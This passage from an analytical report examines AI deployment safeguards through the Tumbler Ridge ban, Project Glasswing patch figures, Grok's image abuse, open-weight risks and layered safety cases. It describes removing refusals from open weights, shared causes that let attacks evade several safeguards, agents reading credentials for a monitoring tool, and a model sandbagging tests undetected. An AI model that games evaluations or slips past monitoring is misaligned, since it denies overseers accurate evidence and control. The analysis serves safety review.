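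Monitoring and correction are weakest when other people have copies of the weights. Locking away the research model behind the attack worked because OpenAI still held the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can neither see how people use their copies nor stop them. In the formula, the share detected is close to zero and the response time is infinite. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because they consider its restrictions largely unenforceable for such models. Outsiders may still notice a danger and build defences against it, but anything the developer does to prevent irreversible harm has to be done before it publishes the weights.

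### Tumbler Ridge

A developer can notice a danger months in advance, correct it within its own service and still fail to prevent deaths. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, and that the company banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life. Most of the dead were children at the local secondary school.

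OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police in 2025 but decided against it, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Its rule required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by Seek Your Sounds, and it judged that the conversations did not meet this standard. It contacted the police after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police earlier, DW reported.

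The banned user opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had published her name, as CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported. OpenAI had a system to stop banned users from coming back, but the company doesn't seem to have known that she had returned.

OpenAI did well on speed, banning the account about eight months before the attack. But a ban was the wrong kind of correction for this danger, because it takes away the model's help, which a person with a gun doesn't need. Only people outside the company, such as the police, doctors or family, could have acted on the danger. A developer that counts banned accounts as harms prevented would have counted this ban as a success in June 2025.

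A report would have given the police eight months to try to prevent the attack, but no one can know whether they would have succeeded. They might have found no grounds to act, or acted and failed.

The word "imminent" in OpenAI's rule meant that the company would involve the police only when very little time was left, which is when a response is least likely to arrive early enough. Such a rule exists because conversations about violence are common and attacks are rare. Many people write violent fiction or voice anger they will never act on, and OpenAI noted that a visit from the police can be distressing. If one in 1,000 flagged users went on to attack someone, reporting all of them would send the police to 999 people who would not have attacked anyone for every attacker.

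A company could also take intermediate steps, such as passing uncertain cases to trained specialists who can look for other signs of danger, or watching more closely for a banned user's return. If someone banned for violent content opens a second account, that is a new warning sign, and the company can act on it without reading everyone's conversations, provided it can recognise the person.

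## What restricting access achieves, and for how long

Access control can keep people away from a model before they have done anything suspicious, whereas banning an account removes one person after a warning sign. Access control can therefore also work against harms that happen too fast for monitoring to stop. It keeps some attackers from using the model at all, and it gives defenders time to protect themselves before attackers have a comparably capable model.

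Restricting access keeps a model from attackers only while the restriction holds and they can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. The benefit can last much longer if defenders use the extra time to fix flaws. Once a hospital has fixed a flaw in its software, attackers can't use that flaw even if they later get a more capable model. If defenders are still checking reports of flaws when attackers catch up, the extra time won't have protected anyone.

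A simple formula shows what the head start depends on. Let $R$ be the length of the restriction in days and $C$ the number of days until attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. Defenders need $s$ days before their first fixes reach users, and then fix $r$ flaws a day, out of a total of $N$. The number fixed in time is

$$F=\min\{N,\; r\cdot\max(0,\,\min(R,C)-s)\}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, the first fixes take 14 days, defenders then fix 5 a day, and attackers can get a similar capability from another source after 180 days. Restricting the model for 13 days would protect nothing, because no fixes would be ready. Restricting it for 100 days would give defenders time to fix 430 flaws, and 180 days would give them time to fix 830. Restricting it for a year would still mean only 830 were fixed before attackers had the capability. If defenders fixed 10 flaws a day instead, they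 would fix all 1,000 in 114 days.

### Project Glasswing

The best-documented attempt to gain time by restricting access is Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely, so that they could find and fix flaws in software that much of the world depends on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that a competitor might soon release one anyway. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

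In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. A head start works best when a developer, like Mozilla, controls its own code and can ship fixes to its users.

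Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. The model identified 6,202 possible flaws that it rated as serious. Anthropic or outside security firms checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

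Anthropic gives three reasons for the low figure. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably issued fixes without announcing them, which Anthropic could easily miss. Maintainers also had too many reports to handle even before Anthropic added more, and some had asked it to slow down.

Later figures make it possible to test the first reason, but they cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with the 14%. The May column comes from dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November column comes from the current version of the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

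| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. The 90 days ended by 20 August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, only 39% of them would have had a fix by November. The May figure was low partly because it came early, but the extra time has not been enough to get most of those flaws patched.

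Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 3 flaws a day and received about 21 new reports a day. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist, and others are too minor to matter. The count also leaves out unannounced fixes. But a patch protects people only after they install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure installation.

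The overload is easy to see among maintainers. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports much of the world's JavaScript software, paused its security operations from 17 September to 6 October to give people a rest. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of this work. A record number of vulnerabilities were still published in September. No emergency came up during the break, but three weeks is long compared with the head starts AI companies have been giving.

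Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Anthropic reports that business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. This suggests that much useful protective work never needed the restricted model. TNW (2026) reported that in August Anthropic set aside 35 million dollars in credits for open-source security, part of it for patching. By the formula above, this is the right thing to spend on, because a higher $r$ helps regardless of what competitors do. However, the credits pay only for AI use, and volunteers still have to read the results.

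### Doubts about the numbers

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was pleased that the project was finding flaws but thought there was "something fishy about the data". Almost nothing had been patched, and Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. As a partial substitute, it publishes on its dashboard a digital fingerprint of the details of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This prevents Anthropic from rewriting a finding afterwards, but outsiders can't yet judge whether the finding is serious, so Schneier's doubt about the data was fair. His claim about other models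 is harder to accept as it stands, because the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. However, the simulations tested the ability to carry out attacks rather than to find flaws, so they don't settle whether his claim is right.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that both the 217 and the 629 come from Anthropic. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in the public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of protection. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that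 neither count includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft make quietly in their own products.

VulnCheck's evidence on the quality of reports is more damaging. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a vast number of devices, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Checking false reports leaves maintainers less time for real ones, so careless reporting lowers $r$ and can use up part of the head start it was meant to exploit.

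VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful head start for defenders could also explain the low number, because publication usually comes after a fix.

An estimate of what restricting access achieves should include some chance that the wrong people get in. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes how a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. By the time of the report, they had used it regularly for two weeks, though not for cybersecurity, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Nobody has linked the group to an attack. The chance of unauthorised access grows with every organisation on the list. Going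 from 50 partners to 200 helps more defenders but also gives intruders four times as many places to try.

### Thirteen days

Two later restrictions were much shorter.

| Model | Who had it first | Start of limited access | General release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners approved by the US government | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Trusted cyber defenders | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

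OpenAI had planned a wide release of GPT-5.6 but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also explains the limit by saying that Sol, the flagship version, was a large step up in ability and that tests can't cover every way people might combine it with other tools. OpenAI also wanted to see whether the safeguards got in the way of ordinary work. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model. According to Quartz (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

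OpenAI objected to making such a procedure permanent, because it keeps the best tools from defenders along with everyone else. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained instead that the administration was deciding "company by company who gets access", without a law or oversight, O'Brien of the Associated Press reported. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because if officials choose the customers case by case, outsiders can't tell whether they are selecting for the ability to protect others or for something else.

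Google restricted access to Argon voluntarily. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding the model from the public for the time being. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. Google also runs a scheme that gives early access to defenders such as governments, hospitals and telephone companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes its purpose as helping them build better defences "before new threats arrive". Less than two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use the model.

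Both periods look too short to serve as head starts. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, so a typical flaw found on the first day of either restriction would still have been unpatched on the last day. The two weeks don't include the time needed to check the report beforehand or install the patch afterwards. Thirteen days is more useful for testing safeguards with real customers or letting officials run their own evaluation.

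Attackers may not get all of a model's abilities when a limited release ends. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, it meant to keep the most sensitive abilities from most users through classifiers and separate levels of access. Anthropic similarly released Fable 5 behind classifiers on 9 June, only a week after writing that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. If such safeguards hold, defenders with special access keep an advantage for longer than 13 days. In the formula, $R$ then runs until someone breaks the safeguards, which for some products takes only hours or days of expert work.

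Developers can also give defenders a model's findings without giving them access to the model. Since August, Anthropic's Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan code that a customer owns and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that the customer never gets the model's raw output. This reaches far more defenders than a list of 200 partners could, provided that Anthropic can verify who owns the code. That is difficult for open-source software, because attackers can download the code too.

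### Grok before and after

It is hard to know how many cyberattacks a restriction has prevented. Researchers have a rarer kind of evidence about the image generator in Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, because they could count what it produced while access was open.

On 29 December 2025 X introduced a Grok feature that let users alter photographs of real people, and many used it to undress them. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, Newswav reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated how many sexualised images Grok made in the 11 days before the first limit. It used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. The Decoder reported that 12,995 of the sample were sexualised, which implies about 3 million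 in total, and that 101 of those probably showed children, which implies about 23,000.

The total for children is based on few cases, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting classification errors. The New York Times (2026) separately made a more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The campaign group's total differs partly because it also includes men and children. Neither total measures how many of the images showed someone who objected, but even a small fraction of either would mean a very large number of victims.

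After X restricted the feature to subscribers, the increase slowed but did not stop, according to *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026), a summary of the Times report. This would be expected, since anyone could get past the limit by paying. The later restriction addressed the harmful function itself, so it should have done more, but there is no comparable estimate for the days after it.

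The slowdown is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the paid limit was not the only change. Several governments had opened investigations, the scandal was widely reported, and some users may have lost interest. Without a similar service that stayed open to compare, nobody can tell how much of the decline the restriction caused. The figures from before the limit are more informative. Grok was producing an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so each day of delay in restricting it did considerable harm.

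Restricting access did not help people whose pictures were already in circulation. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that images from deleted posts also remained available to anyone with their direct URL. If the limits had been in place on 29 December, those images might never have been generated.

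### The same capability elsewhere

The usual objection to restricting a model is that people can get the same capability elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a six-step way to test this. It assesses the marginal risk of an open-weight model, meaning the risk the model adds to what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search.

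1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they would do.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk the open model adds.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse, including work on cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found the research insufficient to determine the marginal risk. Many studies showed that a model could help with something harmful but did not measure how much easier the model made it. This is a valid criticism of alarming demonstrations, but the claim that the marginal risk is zero needs evidence too.

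The Grok episode is a good test of the objection that restricting a capability makes little difference when it is available elsewhere. By January 2026, apps for undressing people in photographs were common, and open-weight image generators had been available for years. Yet the New York Times found that within days of Grok gaining the function, the images on X exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. X had made the capability free and very easy to use, and published the results to a huge audience. Releasing a capability that exists elsewhere adds little risk only if the people who use it would otherwise have found it elsewhere.

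For hacking, restricting access mainly delays attackers. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI needed less time on at least one measure. On 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, though Sol did not produce a complete working attack on a browser in OpenAI's own trials. By September, according to SiliconANGLE, a specialised Google model had scored 86.2% on a test of spotting vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%) and Sol (83.6%).

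Those scores show that several companies have the capability, but not that attackers do. Google offers its specialised model only to approved defenders, and OpenAI puts classifiers in front of Sol. If every company with such a model restricts access to it, each restriction still has an effect, so the objection fails until one company stops or an equally capable open-weight model is released.

Open-weight models are therefore the better measure of $C$. The AI Security Institute estimates that they trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber abilities, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This extrapolates from other models, and the lag may be longer for an unusually large advance. If these dates are roughly right, though, the head start was nearly over by November, when maintainers had patched 12% of the open-source flaws reported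 to them.

A head start of a few months helps less against harms that take defenders years to prepare for. Software makers can patch a flaw within days of learning about it, but vaccines and protective equipment against a new pathogen take much longer. In such cases, restricting access mostly keeps attackers from using the model and gives defenders little lasting protection, so most of the benefit is gone once an equally capable open-weight model appears.

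### Once the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up monitoring as well as restricted access, because the classifiers and logging software run on its servers and are not part of the model file. People who run their own copy do so without these tools unless they add their own.

Training builds refusals of harmful requests into a model's weights, so a downloaded copy has them too. But anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training, which takes far less computing than creating the model did. Jailbreaks can also get past a closed model's refusals, but its developer hosts the model and can quickly fix the weakness for every user. The developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, which those who want the old version for harmful purposes have no reason to do.

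The developer also cannot recall the old version of a published model, since one surviving copy is enough to make more. A court could forbid people to use the model, but that would deter businesses and probably few criminals. A decision to publish a model therefore needs stronger evidence than a decision to let customers use a hosted one.

Openness has considerable benefits, including some for safety. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open models spread the power to decide what a model may do beyond a few companies. Open models let independent scientists study how a model works and repeat each other's experiments, which is difficult when a developer can change or retire the model at any time. They can also reduce society's dependence on a few models that might all share the same weakness.

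Google makes a more commercial case for Gemma 4, its family of open-weight models, which Google Cloud promotes to governments and companies that have to keep data inside their own country or under their own control. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company, however good the safeguards are. It can still run an open model on its own machines, and it can't lose access the way users of Anthropic's two newest models did in June 2026.

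Open models also help defenders whom no company has approved. Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, but Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Volunteers in countries the scheme doesn't cover have the same flaws to fix. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* argues that smaller open-weight models may struggle with complex repairs, though it promotes a competing service.

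For many models these benefits easily outweigh the marginal risk. If a new open-weight model is no better at hacking or biology than those people can already download, publishing it helps attackers little and gives everyone else another option. A developer with a more capable model could wait to publish until open models have caught up, which at the present lag would delay users' access by some months. But some developer has to release the first open model at each new level of capability. That developer can't justify the release by pointing to existing models, because attackers have no unrestricted model at that level until it publishes one, and its release ends the head start for everyone else.

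## Combining the safeguards and the evidence into one judgement

Staged release, monitoring and access control each let some dangerous cases through, so developers use several safeguards together, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for AI because it is common in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where failures are very damaging, systems are complex, and nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. The paper adopts the US nuclear regulator's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Extra layers add less protection if they fail in the same cases as the others.

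### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from one shared cause, such as a way of disguising requests that none of the three can recognise. The disguised requests make up 5% of all dangerous cases, and they get past everything. In the other 95%, each safeguard independently misses 5 cases out of 95. The total is

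$$0.05+0.95\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3\approx 0.0501$$

So 5.0% get through, fifty times as many as before, although each safeguard still misses exactly 10%.

More generally, let $m$ be the miss rate of each safeguard, $k$ the number of safeguards, and $\beta$ the share of misses that come from the shared cause. The share of dangerous cases that gets past all of them is

$$L=\beta m+(1-\beta m)\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,m}{1-\beta m}\right)^k$$

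| Share of misses with a shared cause | Cases that pass three safeguards | Cases that pass four safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

If three safeguards each miss one case in ten, and even one miss in 100 has a cause shared by all three, twice as many cases get past them as when misses are independent. Adding a fourth such safeguard cuts the total tenfold if misses are independent, but barely reduces it if half of them have a shared cause. When that many misses are shared, the developer should work on the shared cause.

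Separate tests of the three safeguards don't show how often all three miss the same case. If a reviewer knows only that each safeguard misses 10% of cases, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if at least one safeguard catches every case, to 10%, if all three miss the same cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) therefore describes testing safeguards both singly and together. Single tests show which component is weak, and combined tests can expose problems in how components interact, even when each works properly on its own.

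Even a small combined test can be useful. By the rule of three, if 60 varied attacks on the whole system all failed, a success rate above 5% would be implausible. Supporting the figure of 0.1% would take 3,000 attacks with no successes.

All these percentages hold only if the mix of cases stays fixed, but attackers choose their methods. Someone who discovers the disguise will use it every time, and others will copy it. Nearly all attacks could then succeed until the developer fixes the weakness.

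An accident in January 1961 shows how a single event can disable several safeguards. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. As Ee and colleagues recount, the fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, leaving only the fourth to prevent a detonation. The accident is a good argument for having a fourth layer, but also a reason not to assume that the four layers fail independently.

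AI safeguards have several likely shared causes of failure:

- The same model family does several of the checks. A classifier and a monitor built from one base model have learned from much of the same data, so wording that fools one may well fool the other.
- One team designs, installs and tests everything. A danger that never occurred to the team will be missing from the rules, the training data and the tests.
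- One configuration controls several safeguards. A wrong setting can switch them all off for some customers, and a stolen password can give an intruder control of them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the security monitoring tool itself.
- All the safeguards rest on one assumption about attackers, for example that each works from a single account. Someone who spreads a project over ten accounts may get past the classifier, the request limit and the human reviewer alike.

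### When another safeguard makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US authorities quickly put more guards at nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add still more. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that such efforts to improve nuclear security can increase the risks they are meant to reduce.

Sagan identified three ways that extra protections can fail to make a system safer. In a common-mode error, one fault defeats several protections at once, as when a guard secretly helps thieves. In social shirking, people make less effort because they expect colleagues to catch what they miss. In overcompensation, people take bigger risks because the protection seems stronger.

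A common-mode error can outweigh the benefit of adding another safeguard. Suppose each safeguard independently misses 10% of dangerous cases, but in 0.5% of cases it also creates an opening past all the others. A monitoring tool might do this if its password unlocks every system it monitors. With one safeguard, about 10% of cases get through. Two reduce this to 2.0% and three to 1.6%, but a fourth raises it back to 2.0% because it lets through more additional cases than it stops.

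Shirking has to be severe before adding a second reviewer reduces safety. Say a reviewer working alone catches 90% of dangerous cases, and the company adds a second reviewer. If both become less careful and their misses are independent, the pair does worse than the single careful reviewer only if each catches less than about 68%. With a smaller loss of care, the second reviewer helps less than expected, but the pair still catches more dangerous cases than the first reviewer did alone.

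Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often real guard forces have backfired. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that it is wrong to treat guards as technical components that don't affect each other's performance. He thought the same problem arose in virtually any system where someone decides how many people to assign to a critical task. That would include AI companies staffing alert review.

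A developer proposing another safeguard should therefore explain what access it needs, who will handle its alerts, and what those people will stop doing to make time for this. This is not a general argument against adding safeguards.

### What a safety case claims

A safety case brings the evidence together in one argument. Developers can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or safe despite having them. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch. The companies therefore had to rely on safeguards to argue that those models were safe.

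Clymer and colleagues give an example of this kind of safety case. Its top claim is that, with the safeguards, the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a limit $T$, such as a number of expected deaths a year. That claim depends on the claims in the table. The claims and evidence come from their paper, and the last column gives examples of findings that should make a developer withdraw each claim.

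| Claim | Evidence | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can push risk above the limit only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' assessment of tests for dangerous abilities | A test or incident reveals another route |
| The developer will correct the deployment within one month | The developer's written policies | A drill or a real incident takes longer |
| Tests don't overstate how well the safeguards work | Representative requests, realistic safeguards, and a red team that earns more by breaking them | Outsiders break the safeguards faster than the red team did |
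| The estimated delay from account bans is cautious | A second red team's attempts to evade identity checks | Verified accounts are cheap on the black market |
| The risk estimate is cautious, even for a sudden failure of all safeguards | Expert judgement of the inputs, and simulations | Attempts become more frequent, or a faster route appears |
| The risk forecast for the next month is below the limit | The current estimate | A new estimate exceeds the limit |
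| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's commitments, and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be able and motivated to remove them | Someone steals the weights, or the company turns the safeguards off for some customers |

Every claim has to be true, so doubts about each one add up. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of three claims, the chance that all three are true is between 70% and 90%, depending on how the doubts are related. With seven claims, it could be as low as 30%. If any claim is false, the top claim is left without support, though the deployment may still be safe.

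Clymer and colleagues state the top claim in two ways: that the assistant does not "pose" risk above the limit, and that it does not "increase" risk above it. The limit could therefore apply to the total risk or only to the added risk. In the earlier worked example, expected damage with safeguards was 0.2 billion dollars a year, of which the deployment added 0.1 billion. The total would exceed a limit of 0.15 billion, but the added damage would not.

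The promise to correct problems within a month also appears in two versions. The month begins either when the developer sees risk rising towards the limit or when it finds risk above the limit. Only the first is consistent with the top claim, because under the second the risk could stay above the limit for a month. The developer's policy of responding before the risk exceeds the limit suggests that the first is intended. Even then, the month doesn't include the time the developer takes to notice the problem, so a reviewer should add that time.

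The evidence for this promise is the policy that contains it, which shows what the developer intends to do but not whether it can. Times recorded in rehearsals would be much better evidence.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use, partly because language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. In 2026, researchers who pushed GPT-6 Astra to do badly in tests found that it could do so undetected. Clymer and colleagues also argued that a model is unlikely to have goals of its own that involve helping novices cause mass harm, which still seems sound. But a developer that reused the argument about ability for a new model would be relying on a claim that is no longer true. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as a continuing process rather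 than a one-time certification, which requires someone to check every claim again whenever the model, the safeguards or the threats change.

### The order of a review

A reviewer can save time by taking the questions in an order where each answer helps with the next.

| Step | Evidence that suffices | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm and the baseline | A specific harm, its cause and scale, and the alternative to this deployment | "The safeguards reduce misuse" |
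| 2. Estimate time to harm | The shortest credible time for this kind of harm, from incidents or timed exercises | An average over many kinds of harm |
| 3. Check monitoring coverage | A list of everywhere the model runs, the share monitored, and the detection rate for planted test cases | A count of banned accounts |
| 4. Rehearse the correction | Timed, unannounced drills that end only when the danger has stopped | A written plan and a list of staff on duty |
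| 5. Test for shared failures | Attacks on the whole system, with a record of which safeguards missed each one | The individual miss rates multiplied together |
| 6. State the residual risk | A range, the assumptions behind it, and what would change it | "The risk is low" |

A reviewer should name the harm first, because the same safeguards may work well against fraud and be useless against a pathogen. The baseline can also change after release. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* documents that in 2025 the published safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors didn't provide similar protection. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement and safeguards that remain more protective than the competitor's. A reviewer should therefore ask which release by a rival would lead the developer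 to relax its safeguards, and who would decide.

Time to harm determines how much the next two steps matter. If harm can follow the first sign within seconds, the reviewer should concentrate on safeguards that block the act in advance. If harm takes months, detection matters more than a fast response.

A company's description of its monitoring is usually about its main product, so gaps elsewhere are easy to miss. Reviewers should ask specifically about internal tests, which were the gap in the Hugging Face incident, and about copies of the model on partners' servers and customers with special privacy terms. Planted cases let the company estimate how many dangers its monitoring misses, because it knows how many cases it planted. It can't estimate this from the dangers it found alone.

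Some companies have published little evidence that their safeguards work, even for their main products. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that xAI said it had "deployed filters" against chemical weapons abuse without explaining what they were or how well they worked, while its model answered direct requests about making sarin, a nerve gas. The reviewer acknowledges that xAI may have intended narrow safeguards that work within their limits. Google DeepMind's report on its model didn't mention that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers. OpenAI and Anthropic published more, including decent evidence of robustness, but not enough for a complete safety case in the reviewer's view. These judgements apply to models from the summer of 2025, and the companies' safeguards have changed since.

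The same review describes a claim that became weaker when its definition changed. Anthropic said it was well protected against most attackers trying to steal its model weights, but its security standard excluded many insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. The company added this exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard. An outside hacker who takes over an insider's account gets the same access, so the exclusion covers more than disloyal employees. A reviewer should compare the current wording of a commitment with the previous version.

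A shutdown drill should test the decision to stop the model as well as the technical work of stopping it. One way is to send a convincing false warning at night, without telling the staff on duty that it is a drill, and measure the time until every copy of the model in the exercise has stopped. This will probably take longer than planned, which is a good reason to run the drill before release.

To test for shared failures, the developer can use the record of which safeguard missed which attack. If two safeguards each miss 10% of 1,000 attacks, and their misses are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 60 get past both, the developer should find out what those 60 have in common. The developer can also switch off one component, such as a login server, and see which safeguards stop working.

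Suppose a company wants to offer a hosted hacking agent to security firms, and the harm is an attack that shuts down a hospital and kills patients. Experts think that without monitoring, the deployment would add between 0.5% and 5% to the yearly chance of such an attack, compared with no deployment. Monitoring covers 95% of use and detects 90% of planted cases there, so it detects 85.5% overall. If attacks take 13 hours on average and the response takes two in drills, then by the exponential time formula 73% of attacks would be prevented. The correction worked in nine out of ten drills, so the share falls to 66%. The remaining third leaves an added risk of about 0.2% to 1.7% a year.

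That range is still too narrow because there were only ten drills. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and including this uncertainty widens the range to roughly 0.1% to 3%. Most of that width comes from the experts' tenfold disagreement about the risk without monitoring, so more drills would narrow the range only a little. The true risk could be above the range if the attack method that evades the monitor also disables the correction.

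If the company had set an annual risk limit of 1% beforehand, this evidence wouldn't show that the deployment meets it. The true risk may well be below 1%, but when deaths are possible, it is sensible to judge by the upper end of the range. The company could then narrow the deployment, for example to fewer firms or to an agent that finds flaws but can't exploit them, and repeat the estimate.

### Who can check the answers

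Developers hold nearly all the evidence, so a review's independence depends on the access they give. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a usage cap. If the cap allowed 200 full attacks a day, they could run 1,000 in five days. Even if none succeeded, they could conclude only that the success rate is probably below 0.3%.

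Cost also limits the tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that companies had asked for a harder test using serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, traced many of the problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have "to stay on their good side". Testers who need a company's permission to test its next model have a reason to soften their criticism.

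More time just before release would solve only part of the problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the important barrier. The Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test, supports this. But public release still matters a great deal for misuse by customers, because it gives them access to the model.

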